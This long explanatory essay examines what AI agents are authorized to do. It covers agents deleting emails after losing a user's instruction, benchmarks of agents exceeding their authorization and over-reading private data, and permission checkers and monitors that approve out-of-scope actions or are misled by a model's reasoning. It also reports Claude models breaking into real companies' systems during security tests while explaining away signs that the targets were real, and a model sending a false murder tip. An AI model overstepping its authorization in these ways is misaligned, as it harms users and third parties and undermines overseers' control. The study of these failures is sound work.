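Losing the instruction was probably not the only cause of the deletions. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of the 100 sessions. In one session they describe, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out.

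After a summary like that, the model cannot tell a user who said to wait from one who authorized the deletions. Developers can prevent much of this loss. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and keep a separate list of standing instructions, which they attached to the summary. Across three kinds of task, the list kept over 90% of the instructions, while ordinary summaries kept an average of at most 12%. In two-option multiple-choice tests, the share of answers that followed the instructions rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

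A lost rule is most dangerous when the model can't reconstruct it from general knowledge. Chen found that compaction increased violations 8.3 times as much for a company's own policies as for basic safety rules. A likely reason is that a model learns in training not to reveal passwords, but not that a particular company requires Dana to approve every invoice.

### Inferring the past from a room

The present may contain traces of a past that nobody recorded. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people have usually already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. Suppose Alice tells a robot to go to a door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. The vase is intact although she has been walking around the room, so she has probably been avoiding it.

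This evidence can be strong. Suppose someone who didn't care about the vase would break it on one walk in three, and someone who cared would never break it. If Alice didn't care, the vase would survive ten walks less than 2% of the time. An intact vase is therefore about 58 times as likely if she cares as if she doesn't.

Shah and colleagues' method does this for many possible preferences at once. For each set of preferences θ, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to the present state *s*₀:

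*p*(*s*₀ | θ) = Σ *p*(history | θ)

The method then searches for the preferences that make the present state most likely, and the robot weighs them against its instructions. In small simulated worlds, the robot avoided the vase. It also started picking apples after finding some in a basket near the trees. In another world, where one of two batteries was missing and a toy train was running, the robot used the remaining battery to keep the train going. Methods that only penalized changes to the surroundings did not pick apples, and they let the train stop unless the instructions mentioned the train.

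The method failed when the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken. The vase would have been intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learned nothing from its condition and broke it. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it considered more routes and avoided the vase. Shah and colleagues also gave the robot a complete model of how each world worked and a list of features that might matter. A robot in a real house would not have these.

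*RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) proposes extracting human preferences from the neural network of an agent that has learned to act around simulated people. In the paper, a classifier that used the raw state of an environment to predict whether the environment satisfied human preferences scored 0.8, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Such methods can recover only the parts of the past that left a trace. A stolen bicycle is about as likely to be in a garage as one received as a gift, so seeing it there hardly changes the odds that it was stolen. An inbox full of old newsletters could belong to someone who wants to keep them or to someone who has never found time to delete them.

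### How much a system should remember

Remembering more would help in many of these cases, but it would also intrude on the privacy of the people in the records. A household assistant that heard Omar give the bicycle away might also have heard him discuss his divorce. His visitors may not know that it keeps a record.

One way to protect people's privacy is to store only the history a rule requires. A platform that suspends accounts after three warnings could keep the number of warnings and delete the posts that prompted them. But a user who thinks a warning was a mistake would then have no record to support an appeal, and nobody can predict every detail that will later matter.

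A system with a long memory can also judge people by things that are no longer true of them. If a model remembered across sessions that a user once said he wanted to kill his sister, a bad joke could count against him for years. Kumar and Yeoh cite research showing that people become more willing to forgive wrongs as time passes, and a system could give old remarks less weight for the same reason.

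How quickly the system should forget a past event depends on the kind of event. A warning about a rude post can reasonably expire after a year of good behavior, but a promise should normally last until the person who made it has kept it or the other person has released them. If Lena stole the bicycle, she still owes it to Omar ten years later, even if by then nobody should treat her as a thief.

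## What a tool-using agent has been authorized to do

Summer Yue's agent was able to delete her emails, but she had told it to wait for her approval. An agent's *authorization scope* is the set of actions a principal has permitted, as distinct from those the agent is technically able to take. Yue had stated a limit, though the agent later lost the instruction. Users often don't state such limits, and the agent then has to work out what they would allow.

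### Able, permitted and entitled

An office assistant with a master key can open every desk in the building. If her manager asks her to fetch a contract from his desk, she has permission to open that one. If he asks her to look through a colleague's desk, she has the key and his permission, but he may have no right to give that permission.

The agent clearing the shared folder may also be able to delete files the user hasn't permitted it to delete, and the user may permit deletions they aren't entitled to authorize. The instruction to delete "every file older than two years" is good evidence of what the user has permitted, though it may cover files the user forgot were there. The agent can't tell from the instruction who owns the files, which decides whether the user is entitled to have them deleted.

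In the law of agency, an agent has *actual authority* to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said and done. Someone hired to sell a car may let a buyer take it for a drive, because that is a normal part of selling cars, but may not include the owner's trailer to close the deal. An agent that reasonably interprets an unclear instruction can be within its authority even if the principal meant something else.

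Authority doesn't depend on how things turn out. If the trailer was worthless and the owner is delighted with the sale, the agent still exceeded its authority. The owner can *ratify* the sale afterward, which gives it the same effect as if the agent had been authorized to make it, but the agent can't count on that.

A principal can't waive other people's rights. A worker who takes a neighbor's lumber on the boss's orders has done what the boss authorized, but may still have to pay the neighbor for it.

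These rules apply to AI agents only by analogy, because software is not a legal person that can agree to act for someone. The analogy is still a good one since, as Zhang and colleagues point out, an AI agent, like a human agent, receives much of its authority in ordinary language, while conventional software defines permissions exactly, for instance by listing what each job role may open.

### How often agents exceed their instructions

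Zhang and colleagues introduce AuthorizationBench, their October 2026 benchmark, with the example of a user called Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some messages. The deleted emails were only promotions, so she has lost nothing of value. A test that checks only for harm would pass this agent, even though the agent made a decision that Emily had kept for herself.

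The researchers started from 44 documented cases in which an agent did something its user had not authorized. For each, they recorded the user's instruction, what would count as finishing the job, and which actions the user had not authorized. In one task, the user lets the agent consult an online forum about a programming error but not post there. An agent that posts the user's code and then reports the correct fix has finished the job but exceeded its authorization.

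They added 242 variations on these cases, for a total of 286 tasks. They ran each task with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three *harnesses* (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 6,864 runs. The harnesses did not block the unauthorized actions, so only the agent's own choices kept it within bounds.

Agents acted outside their authorization in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. The rate was 19.1% in runs where the agent finished the job, so a completed task is no sign that the agent stayed within its limits.

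The 19.2% is not an estimate for everyday use. Every task derives from a case in which some agent had already overstepped, which probably raises the rate. But the researchers counted only the unauthorized actions they had listed beforehand, so they could have missed others.

More reasoning barely changed the rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. The agents may have spent their extra reasoning on how to finish the task and little of it on whether they were allowed to. A missing fact would also produce this result, because thinking longer about the same input can't supply it. But that may not be the explanation here, because Zhang and colleagues chose cases in which the instruction itself set the limit, so a careful reader could often have found it.

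The agents were not clearly more careful when more was at stake. In 91 pairs of tasks, the unauthorized action would directly harm someone's safety or privacy in one version but not in the other. Agents took it in 17.9% of runs with the harm and 20.8% without, a difference that could easily be chance. In another 87 pairs, one version contained a *prompt injection*, planted text that tries to make the agent overstep, and the other only ordinary pressures, which can come through sources such as old records or coworkers' messages. Agents overstepped more often under the ordinary pressures (23.5% against 17.6%). Developers have trained models to resist planted commands, which may explain this difference.

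### Agents that consulted the user

The simulated user in AuthorizationBench doesn't volunteer the limits of the agent's authorization, but if the agent asks, the user refuses any proposed action outside those limits. In 31.8% of runs, the agent consulted this user before finishing the job. It exceeded its authorization in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the others.

The figures show an association between asking and fewer of these failures, but they don't establish that asking prevents about a third of them, because the agents decided for themselves when to ask. An agent that happens to start a run cautiously may both ask a question and show more restraint later, and it might have shown that restraint without asking. Some tasks may also invite questions and offer little temptation to overstep.

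The odds of overstepping were 40% lower in runs with a consultation, even after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. Adjusting for model mattered because 45.6% of Claude Sonnet 5's runs included a consultation, compared with only 8.3% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's, so a difference between models could have produced the lower odds. The researchers did not adjust for how tempting each task was.

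The bias could also run the other way. If agents ask mainly when they are close to a limit, the runs with questions contain harder decisions, and asking may help more than the raw figures suggest. An experiment could settle this by removing the ability to ask from a random half of the runs. Asking probably has some real effect, because an agent that asks this simulated user whether it may delete some files gets a truthful answer, though a question about how to format the report would not protect the files.

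### Reading more than the request needs

An agent can exceed its authorization without changing anything. If a customer asks a bank's agent for her checking balance, one lookup is enough, but the agent may also read her card details and recent purchases. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured this behavior in *OVERACT*. They gave seven models from four Chinese developers 720 requests in eight areas, such as banking, healthcare and email. Each area had six tools for looking up or handling private information. Two annotators marked the smallest set of tools that would satisfy the literal words of each original request, and the researchers counted the calls beyond that set.

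All seven models called more tools than necessary, making about 0.7 unnecessary calls per request on average. The models made almost none when requests were precise. When the researchers reworded the same requests vaguely, the models called 2.7 times as many tools as necessary.

Part of that increase arises because the researchers used the same list of necessary tools for the precise and vague versions of each request. But a customer who asks "How am I doing for money?" has arguably allowed the agent to look at more than a customer who asks for a checking balance has. People who reviewed 340 of the extra calls judged 93% of them unwanted when the request was precise and 64% when it was vague. They wanted about 16% of the extra calls made for vague requests. Agents do make unwanted calls, but the benchmark's strict definition of necessary makes the problem look worse than many users would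 find it.

The researchers suggest that the models behave as if leaving out a useful lookup were much worse than making a needless one. Let *r* be the cost of missing a needed lookup divided by the cost of making an unneeded one. A lookup is then worth making if the probability that the request needs it is above

1 / (1 + *r*)

If a missed lookup is nine times as bad as an unnecessary one, the agent should make any lookup with more than a 10% chance of being needed. Vague requests make many lookups somewhat plausible, so such an agent would read a lot of private data when handling them. The researchers offer this as an interpretation that fits the results, but they have not shown that the models compute anything like it.

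Telling each model exactly which tools it could use removed nearly all the excess calls, and the models still made 95% of the necessary ones. When the list allowed a few extra tools, the models used those too, roughly in proportion to how many there were. Asking a model to justify each planned call against the user's words slightly increased the excess, because the model could find a reason for almost any call. Justification reduced the excess only when the model also had to remove the calls it couldn't justify.

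### Approving actions one at a time

Many agents ask the user to approve each risky action. This gives the decision to the right person, but a long task can produce dozens of requests, and people stop reading them. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, describe how users click "Allow" by reflex or choose "Always Allow", which permits far more than they intended. In their example, a user answering a question about a product lets the agent search for the price list. The same permission later lets the agent search the user's entire home directory, because the software recorded which tool the user had approved but not where the tool could search.

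Several companies have therefore given the decision to a second AI system. Anthropic calls its version, for the coding agent Claude Code, *auto mode*. As Anthropic describes it, a classifier examines each proposed action that the user's settings don't already allow. If a rule prohibits the action, the classifier blocks it and sends the agent the reason, and the agent can try something else. After three blocks in a row, the user gets a request to approve the action.

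A permission checker of this kind can save the user many interruptions, but it has to judge whether the user would have agreed. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how well the checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code make that judgment. The agents worked through 128 maintenance tasks, such as canceling jobs and restarting services, and the researchers recorded each action that went to a checker. An answer key for each task listed what the agent was allowed to change.

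| Checker | Out-of-scope actions it approved | Permitted actions it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |

None of the three checkers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones. The figures are a poor guide to which product is best, because each checker judged its own agent's actions.

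### Missing rules and weak judgment

In one task, a user gives an agent a range of project numbers and asks it to delete old files from software experiments. The agent proposes deleting some files that belong to another user, and the checker approves. According to the answer key, the agent was allowed to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention this limit.

As in that case, the rule that put the action out of scope appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned for 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions. A user who wanted only her own files deleted could have sent the same message as one who wanted the whole range cleared.

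Yang and colleagues then resubmitted the recorded actions, changing one condition at a time. Stronger models did not reliably help. With a stronger OpenAI model, the Codex checker approved 82 of the 84 out-of-scope actions, up from 77 with the original model in the same test. Claude Code's approvals fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger Claude model refused to answer at the second stage of checking. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked far more legitimate work.

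Giving the checkers more context did not reliably help either. In a common test with nine models, they approved 58% of out-of-scope actions with the standard information, 62% when they could also read what the agent's tools had returned, and 59% when they could see details such as each item's owner as well. A checker that knows a file belongs to someone else can tell whether the agent may act on it only if there is a rule about other people's files.

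The researchers stated the rule by adding a sentence to each request to specify which owner's items the agent could change, in which part of the system and for which project. This reduced the share of out-of-scope actions that the three products approved to between 8% and 26%, from between 67% and 92% when they judged the original requests again. They also blocked fewer permitted actions, so they had not simply become stricter. Once the checkers in the common test had the rule, the extra context became useful and reduced their errors from 9% to 1%.

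This is good evidence that the checkers mainly lacked facts. If weak judgment had been the main problem, stronger models should have done better on the original requests. But the added sentences came from the answer key the researchers had used to label the actions, so the experiment shows only that a checker can usually apply a complete and correct rule. It does not show how a real user would come to write such a rule, or what would happen if the rule were incomplete or wrong.

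An agent can also sometimes guess a missing rule. A thoughtful assistant who saw a colleague's name on the files would probably hesitate to delete them, so some of the errors about ownership may be failures of judgment. But good judgment would not reveal which of her own projects the user wanted to leave alone.

Some errors remained because a checker didn't follow a rule it had been given. In one round with the added sentences, the Codex checker rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized but only medium in risk, and approved 16 of them. Its explanations for nearly all of those 16 mentioned that the action was small or reversible.

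The added sentences helped the agents as well as the checkers. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks with these sentences included, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action. Claude Code left the system in the correct final state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%. But all the evidence on wrongly approved actions comes from one set of tasks, whose designers made the requests ambiguous on purpose.

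Software can help users state such rules without writing them out. Li and colleagues built a program that offers more specific choices when it asks for approval, such as letting the agent search only the sales folder. If the user chooses that option, the program allows later searches in that folder without asking, but asks again if the agent tries to search elsewhere. In a study with 16 people, participants chose lasting permissions 3.5 times as often when they could limit them this way. A sample that small can't show how people would use the program after months of routine work.

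### Whether the target is real and its owner agreed

A user's clear instructions are not enough to authorize an action that affects someone else's property. This matters in computer security, where companies pay testers to break into their systems. Without the owner's consent, the same break-in would be a crime. If the target is a simulation, no outsider's consent is needed. An agent told to attack a target therefore needs to know whether the target is real and, if it is, whether the owner agreed.

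Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organizations during security tests. The tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the exercises had left the internet connected. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could search. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in records that its first search had missed.

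| Model | How it came to a real target | What it did | How it described the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally disabled its own target and couldn't end the task | Took administrator control of an outside system and read one person's personal information | Part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | Copied user data and deleted records | Real, but part of the exercise |
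| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed | Used a security company's credentials to enter its database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule | Broke into one company's system, then stopped | Simulated, until it recognized a real company |

The connection was already open, so the models had not broken out of the test. Some early reports said they had, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on this point. The open connection made the attacks possible but didn't authorize them, just as having a master key doesn't give an office assistant permission to open every desk. Anthropic had told the models to attack, but it had no right to permit attacks on companies that had never heard of the exercise.

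### What the models could have known

Anthropic's first explanation mostly concerned facts hidden from the models. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is how well the models' behavior matches what their developers intend. The models had been told something false, and such exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target was weak evidence that anything was wrong.

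In September, Anthropic revised this account and concluded that the models had reasoned about the evidence in a biased way and had been reckless, which it defined as being willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. It also said that its July claims about what a model believed were too strong, given that they were based on the model's own statements.

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of information it had received during the incident, one at a time and without the earlier history. The copies judged that 79% of these pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the original model clearly labeled evidence as a sign of the real internet after only 1% of its actions. So the input contained many signs that the target was real, and the model explained them away. For example, when security companies' scanners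 installed its package, it took them for actors in the exercise.

When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with added evidence that the systems were real, Mythos 5 more often mentioned that they might be real but went ahead about as often as before. It stopped using the real software registry only when a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated registry to use instead in 22% of the replays.

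Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that the company was real but assumed the company had agreed to take part, because the exercise network could reach it and the names matched. In replays, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the business was several years old barely changed this. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and in almost all of those cases the model only read from the system. When the person running the test directly prohibited it from acting, it never went ahead.

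The owner's consent was the fact that mattered, but this model's reasoning raised the question of ownership or authorization in only 1.5% of the replays. When Anthropic asked whether it was authorized, it usually answered yes. When Anthropic then asked who had given the authorization and whether it covered a real company's system, the model answered every time that it did not cover one. The model could have worked this out unprompted, so its failure was partly one of attention.

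A model can also become less likely to follow a limit on scope while the limit is still in its context. Anthropic inserted a reminder into the Mythos 5 record that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three more steps after the reminder.

All of these findings come from Anthropic's study of its own models, and other AI models did much of the grading. Replays can't fully reproduce the original situation. Anthropic has given METR, an independent research organization, access to the records for a separate investigation.

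### Checkers, clearer limits and newer models

Anthropic also tested whether auto mode would have stopped the attacks had it been running. Its classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. Anthropic thinks the last figure may be low because the classifier has instructions to allow security exercises, and this attack looked like one. If so, the classifier, like the models it was checking, couldn't distinguish an exercise from a real break-in from the actions alone.

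Biased reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. A separate monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning along with its actions flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it concluded from the reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) advises outside testers to replace "You do not have internet access" in prompts with "You should not access the internet." The first sentence is a factual claim, and a model that relies on it may infer that anything it can reach must be part of the exercise. The second limits what the model is authorized to do whether or not the connection is open, so a model that follows it does the right thing without having to determine which is the case.

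In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access. The false statement about the internet therefore can't fully explain this model's behavior, and better wording would not have prevented every such case.

In simulated versions of the Mythos 5 incident, two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took at least one severely harmful action in 31% and 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The later models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic doesn't know how often they would reach that conclusion wrongly, and a model that treats every doubtful case as a simulation will eventually harm a real person.

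Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, quotes the security researcher Charlie Eriksen asking who is ultimately responsible when an autonomous agent acts outside its intended boundaries. The worker who took the neighbor's lumber could be made to pay for it, but an AI model has no money and can't be sued. That leaves the people who set the task and those who left the connection open. Anthropic wrote in July that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

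### A false tip about a murder

Another test reached real people through a web form. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that one of the pages was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled out the site's form, indicating that it might have information about a killing.

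The police site accepts tips from anyone, so the model was able to send one. Its instructions told it to carry out tasks on web pages, which would include filling out a form, so it may have stayed within their literal wording. But nobody at Anthropic could have given it permission to mislead a murder investigation. If the model treated the page as practice material, it was wrong about something that would have been obvious to the police and the victim's family.

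The website had marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to detectives. The police learned of it only in October, when Anthropic told them. Anthropic also disclosed that a model had submitted forms on another government website when it was supposed to stop before the last step. A person practicing on a form can usually leave it unsent, and a tester can give a model the same option by having it work on a copy of the page.

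## What an agent ought to do when the deciding fact is unknown

An agent clearing old files from a shared folder can't wait until it knows everything about them. Saying that it "ought" to delete them can mean two things. The *objective ought* depends on all the facts, including those the agent can't know. If the files belong to a colleague, the agent objectively ought to leave them alone. The *evidence-relative ought* depends on the agent's evidence. If a normally reliable record lists the files as the user's, the agent ought in this sense to delete them, even if the record is wrong.

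A well-known case about a doctor shows that the evidence-relative ought differs from a best guess at the objective one.

### A choice that is certainly not the best

Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, describes a doctor, Jill, whose patient John has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which.

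Jill should surely prescribe A, even though she knows it isn't the best drug for John, because anyone with all the facts would prescribe the cure. So she can't be choosing the drug most likely to be best. If, for illustration, relief is worth 8, a full cure 10 and death −1,000, then drug A is worth about 8, while B and C are each worth −495 on average.

*Objectivists* hold that what people ought to do depends on all the facts. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines a man, Billy, who comes home and flips his hall switch as he does every evening. This badly burns his neighbor Alice, through a series of coincidences that nobody could have predicted. Thomson thinks Billy ought not to have flipped the switch, but Scanlon thinks it was permissible. Graham, in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, describes the dispute as one about which facts make an act wrong.

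One could say that Thomson and Scanlon are both right, in different senses of "ought". Kiesewetter (2011), in *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent*, and Fox (2019), in *Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance*, reply that this distinction doesn't help Jill. She may know that she objectively ought not to give A and that, relative to her evidence, she ought to, but she still has to write one prescription and needs to know which sense should guide her.

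### Zimmerman's defense of the evidence-relative view

Michael Zimmerman thinks only the evidence-relative sense of "ought" is about real obligation. On his Prospective View, people ought to make the most reasonable bet, given the evidence available to them and what is at stake.

The objectivist G. E. Moore answered views of this kind by separating wrongness from blame. Suppose a driver pulls out of a side road without slowing down, and there happens to be no traffic. Moore would say she is to blame for taking the risk but did nothing wrong. Zimmerman (2007), in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, accepts that the distinction is powerful but thinks Jackson's case defeats this use of it. In his version, a doctor is driving to a patient. Route A takes 30 minutes. Of routes B and C, one takes 25 minutes and the other two hours because of roadworks, and she doesn't know which. Tossing a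 coin between B and C would take 72.5 minutes on average, so she ought to take A, although she knows it isn't the fastest.

If she tosses the coin and is lucky, her patient gets help five minutes sooner. Zimmerman thinks the patient could still be angry if he learned of the gamble, and would be right to say she had wronged him.

Zimmerman also argues that a conscientious person doesn't knowingly do wrong, and that a conscientious doctor in Jill's position would prescribe the drug that brings partial relief. Objectivism implies that prescribing it is wrong, and Jill knows enough to work this out, so he concludes that objectivism is false.

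An objectivist can reject the first premise. Perhaps conscientious people care more about avoiding grave wrongs than minor ones, and would knowingly commit a minor one to avoid a 50% chance of killing someone. This reply is consistent, but it means Jill can't decide what to prescribe by asking which act is wrong. She has to weigh possible wrongs by their probability and seriousness, which is very close to what Zimmerman tells her to do.

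On the evidence-relative view, what people ought to do depends on their evidence, not on what they believe is best. Kiesewetter points out that if it depended on belief, someone could escape an obligation by refusing to believe an inconvenient truth. Claude Mythos 5 explained away the signs that its target was real. Its evidence meant it should have stopped, even though it did nothing wrong if judged by its stated belief that everything was simulated. Zimmerman adds that people can have obligations about what evidence they have, so a doctor who could easily have checked for roadworks may have had a duty to do so.

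### Advice and inquiry

The evidence-relative view has the most trouble with advice. Suppose that before prescribing anything, Jill asks a colleague, Jack, who knows that drug C is the cure. He tells her that she ought to give C. His claim seems true, and it seems to answer the question she was asking herself. But on the evidence she has when he speaks, she ought to give A, so the view appears to make his advice false.

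Looking for evidence raises a similar problem. If Jill's evidence already settles what she ought to do, she has no reason to read another journal article to find out. Objectivists can easily explain both advice and inquiry, because on their view advisers and inquirers are trying to discover what the facts require.

Kiesewetter (2018), in *What kind of perspectivism?*, discusses two answers Zimmerman gave. Zimmerman first said that Jack could be justified in giving this advice even though it wasn't yet true. He later took Jill to be asking what she would be obligated to do if she and Jack both did everything they ought to in the meantime. Kiesewetter objects with a case in which Jack knows the answer but just shrugs. If Jack had behaved as he should, Jill would have learned which drug was the cure, and giving A would have been wrong. But a conscientious doctor with such an unhelpful colleague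 would still prescribe A.

Kiesewetter's own solution is that what Jill ought to do depends on the evidence she will have when she acts. Jack's advice is true because by then he will have told her about C. If he is out of earshot, she ought to give A, and Kiesewetter thinks Jack should agree on reflection. An awkward consequence is that if Jack decides to keep his knowledge to himself, he can truthfully tell Jill that she ought to give A while knowing that C would cure John. Kiesewetter accepts this but says the remark would be misleading, because people expect advice to reflect the best information the adviser could share.

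That drawback seems acceptable, and the point about timing is useful for an agent that can still make inquiries. Kiesewetter thinks that if Jill knows someone in the room can identify the cure, she should say she doesn't yet know what she ought to do, rather than conclude that she ought to give A. An agent that can still message the colleague is in the same position, and whether it should send the message depends on how valuable the answer would be.

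### What a question is worth

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the old files are the colleague's. Wrongly deleting them causes a loss of 100, wrongly leaving them a loss of 5, and asking someone a loss of 1. Suppose also, for now, that whoever the agent asks knows the answer and tells the truth.

| Option | Loss if the files are the user's (90%) | Loss if they are the colleague's (10%) | Expected loss |
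|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Leave alone | 5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Ask, then act on the answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Leaving the files alone is wrong nine times out of ten, but its expected loss is less than half that of deleting them. This calculation weights each error by its loss, unlike the bound on errors from identical inputs, which counted all errors equally.

If the agent can't ask, it should delete the files only when the chance *p* that they are the colleague's satisfies

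100 × *p* < 5 × (1 − *p*)

This means that *p* must be below 5/105, or about 4.8%.

The *value of information* is the expected loss that an agent avoids by learning a fact before it acts. Without asking, the agent loses at least 4.5 on average. A truthful answer would remove that loss, so its value is 4.5. Asking adds a loss of 1, which leaves a net gain of 3.5. With that added loss, asking is the best option whenever *p* is between 1% and 80%. Below 1% the agent should delete the files without asking, and above 80% it should leave them.

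Asking, like drug A, is never the best option given all the facts, because someone who knew whose files they were would have no reason to ask. An objectivist who disregarded the agent's ignorance would have to say that it never ought to ask. Kiesewetter makes the general point that if a lack of knowledge played no role in what people ought to do, it would seem that they never ought to learn anything.

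Real answers are sometimes wrong. Suppose the person answers correctly 90% of the time, whoever owns the files. Asking adds 1 to the expected loss. The agent wrongly deletes the colleague's files with probability 0.1 × 0.1, which adds another 1, and wrongly leaves the user's files with probability 0.9 × 0.1, which adds 0.45. The total is 2.45, still well below 4.5. Asking is worthwhile if the person is right more than about 76% of the time.

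Suppose the person always says "go ahead", perhaps because he wants the folder cleared and hasn't looked inside. The agent learns nothing from this answer, so it should leave the files alone. Its expected loss is then 5.5, which is worse than if it had left them alone without asking. If it trusts the answer and deletes the files, its expected loss is 11.

This person is also right 90% of the time, because 90% of such folders hold only the user's files. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose whom to ask. The agent needs someone who would say "stop" when the files are the colleague's.

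The result also depends on whose losses the agent counts. The 100 is mostly the colleague's loss. If an agent counted only what its user stood to lose, perhaps 5 for an embarrassing apology, deleting the files would have an expected loss of 0.5, which is lower than the expected loss from asking.

### Wrongs that convenience may not outweigh

In the model, a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh any loss. If the user's loss from leaving the files were 12 instead of 5 and the agent had nobody to ask, the average loss would be 10.8 from leaving them and 10 from deleting them, so the agent should delete them. That may be acceptable for files, but the same arithmetic would also allow a care robot to wash a woman who has probably not consented, if the wash saved the staff enough time.

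Many people think consent works as a *constraint*, a rule against a kind of act that holds even when breaking it would do more good. Constraints are hard to combine with uncertainty. Jackson and Smith, in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, consider a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, and nobody can be sure whether the skier means to kill them or has no idea that anyone is below. If the skier means to kill them, shooting may be legitimate defense. If the skier doesn't know they are there, an absolute rule against intentionally killing the innocent prohibits it.

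An absolute rule against washing patients without their consent is hard to apply when consent is uncertain. If the rule applied whenever there was any chance of breaking it, a robot could never wash anyone, because it can never be certain that a patient consents. If the rule applied only when a violation was certain, it would almost never apply, because a patient who says no might conceivably be joking.

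The usual compromise is a probability threshold. With a threshold of 5%, a rule excludes any act that has more than a 5% chance of violating it, and the agent weighs the harms and benefits of the remaining acts. A rule against deleting other people's files would then exclude deleting files that have a 10% chance of being a colleague's, however much the user wanted the space. The exact threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but so are many useful limits, such as speed limits.

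Small risks that add up are a more serious problem for thresholds. Suppose that an agent has 20 folders to clear, each with an independent 4% chance of holding a colleague's files. Each deletion is below the threshold. The chance that at least one of them destroys a colleague's files is

1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 56%

So the rule allows each deletion but prohibits deleting all 20 in a single act. Jackson and Smith raise this kind of objection, because it seems that someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both.

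A defender could apply the threshold to the whole series. To keep the total risk for 1,000 folders below 5%, the risk for each could be no more than about 1 in 20,000. Whether the agent could clear one folder would then depend on how many others it had to clear. For a model that runs in millions of conversations, it is also unclear where a series ends. The defender could instead judge each act separately and accept that the verdict on the whole series may differ. That keeps the rule usable, but it lets an agent divide a risky job into steps that are each permitted.

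Expected losses don't have this problem, because they add up. At a 4% risk, deleting one folder has an expected loss of 4, and leaving it has an expected loss of 4.8. For 20 folders the expected losses are 80 and 96, so deleting is better in both cases. The drawback is that nothing has absolute protection.

Zimmerman's view suggests instead that people's rights are about risk. He thinks that if he borrows a book and promises to return it by Friday, the lender has a right that he choose the method most likely to get it back by then. If he chooses the best delivery service and it loses the book, he has not violated that right. A patient would then have a right that a robot take no avoidable chance of touching her without her consent.

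This explains why a reckless robot wrongs a patient who turns out to be willing. It is less convincing about a careful robot that touches an unwilling patient. Bolinger's doctor, who relied on a form that the patient had never signed, seems to have wronged the patient despite being blameless. A critic whom Zimmerman quotes makes a similar objection, using the example of a diary, that making someone's secrets likely to come out doesn't violate her right to keep them private unless they do come out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* lists constraints and the moral significance of imposing risks among the difficulties for a theory of such decisions.

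### Probabilities that nobody knows

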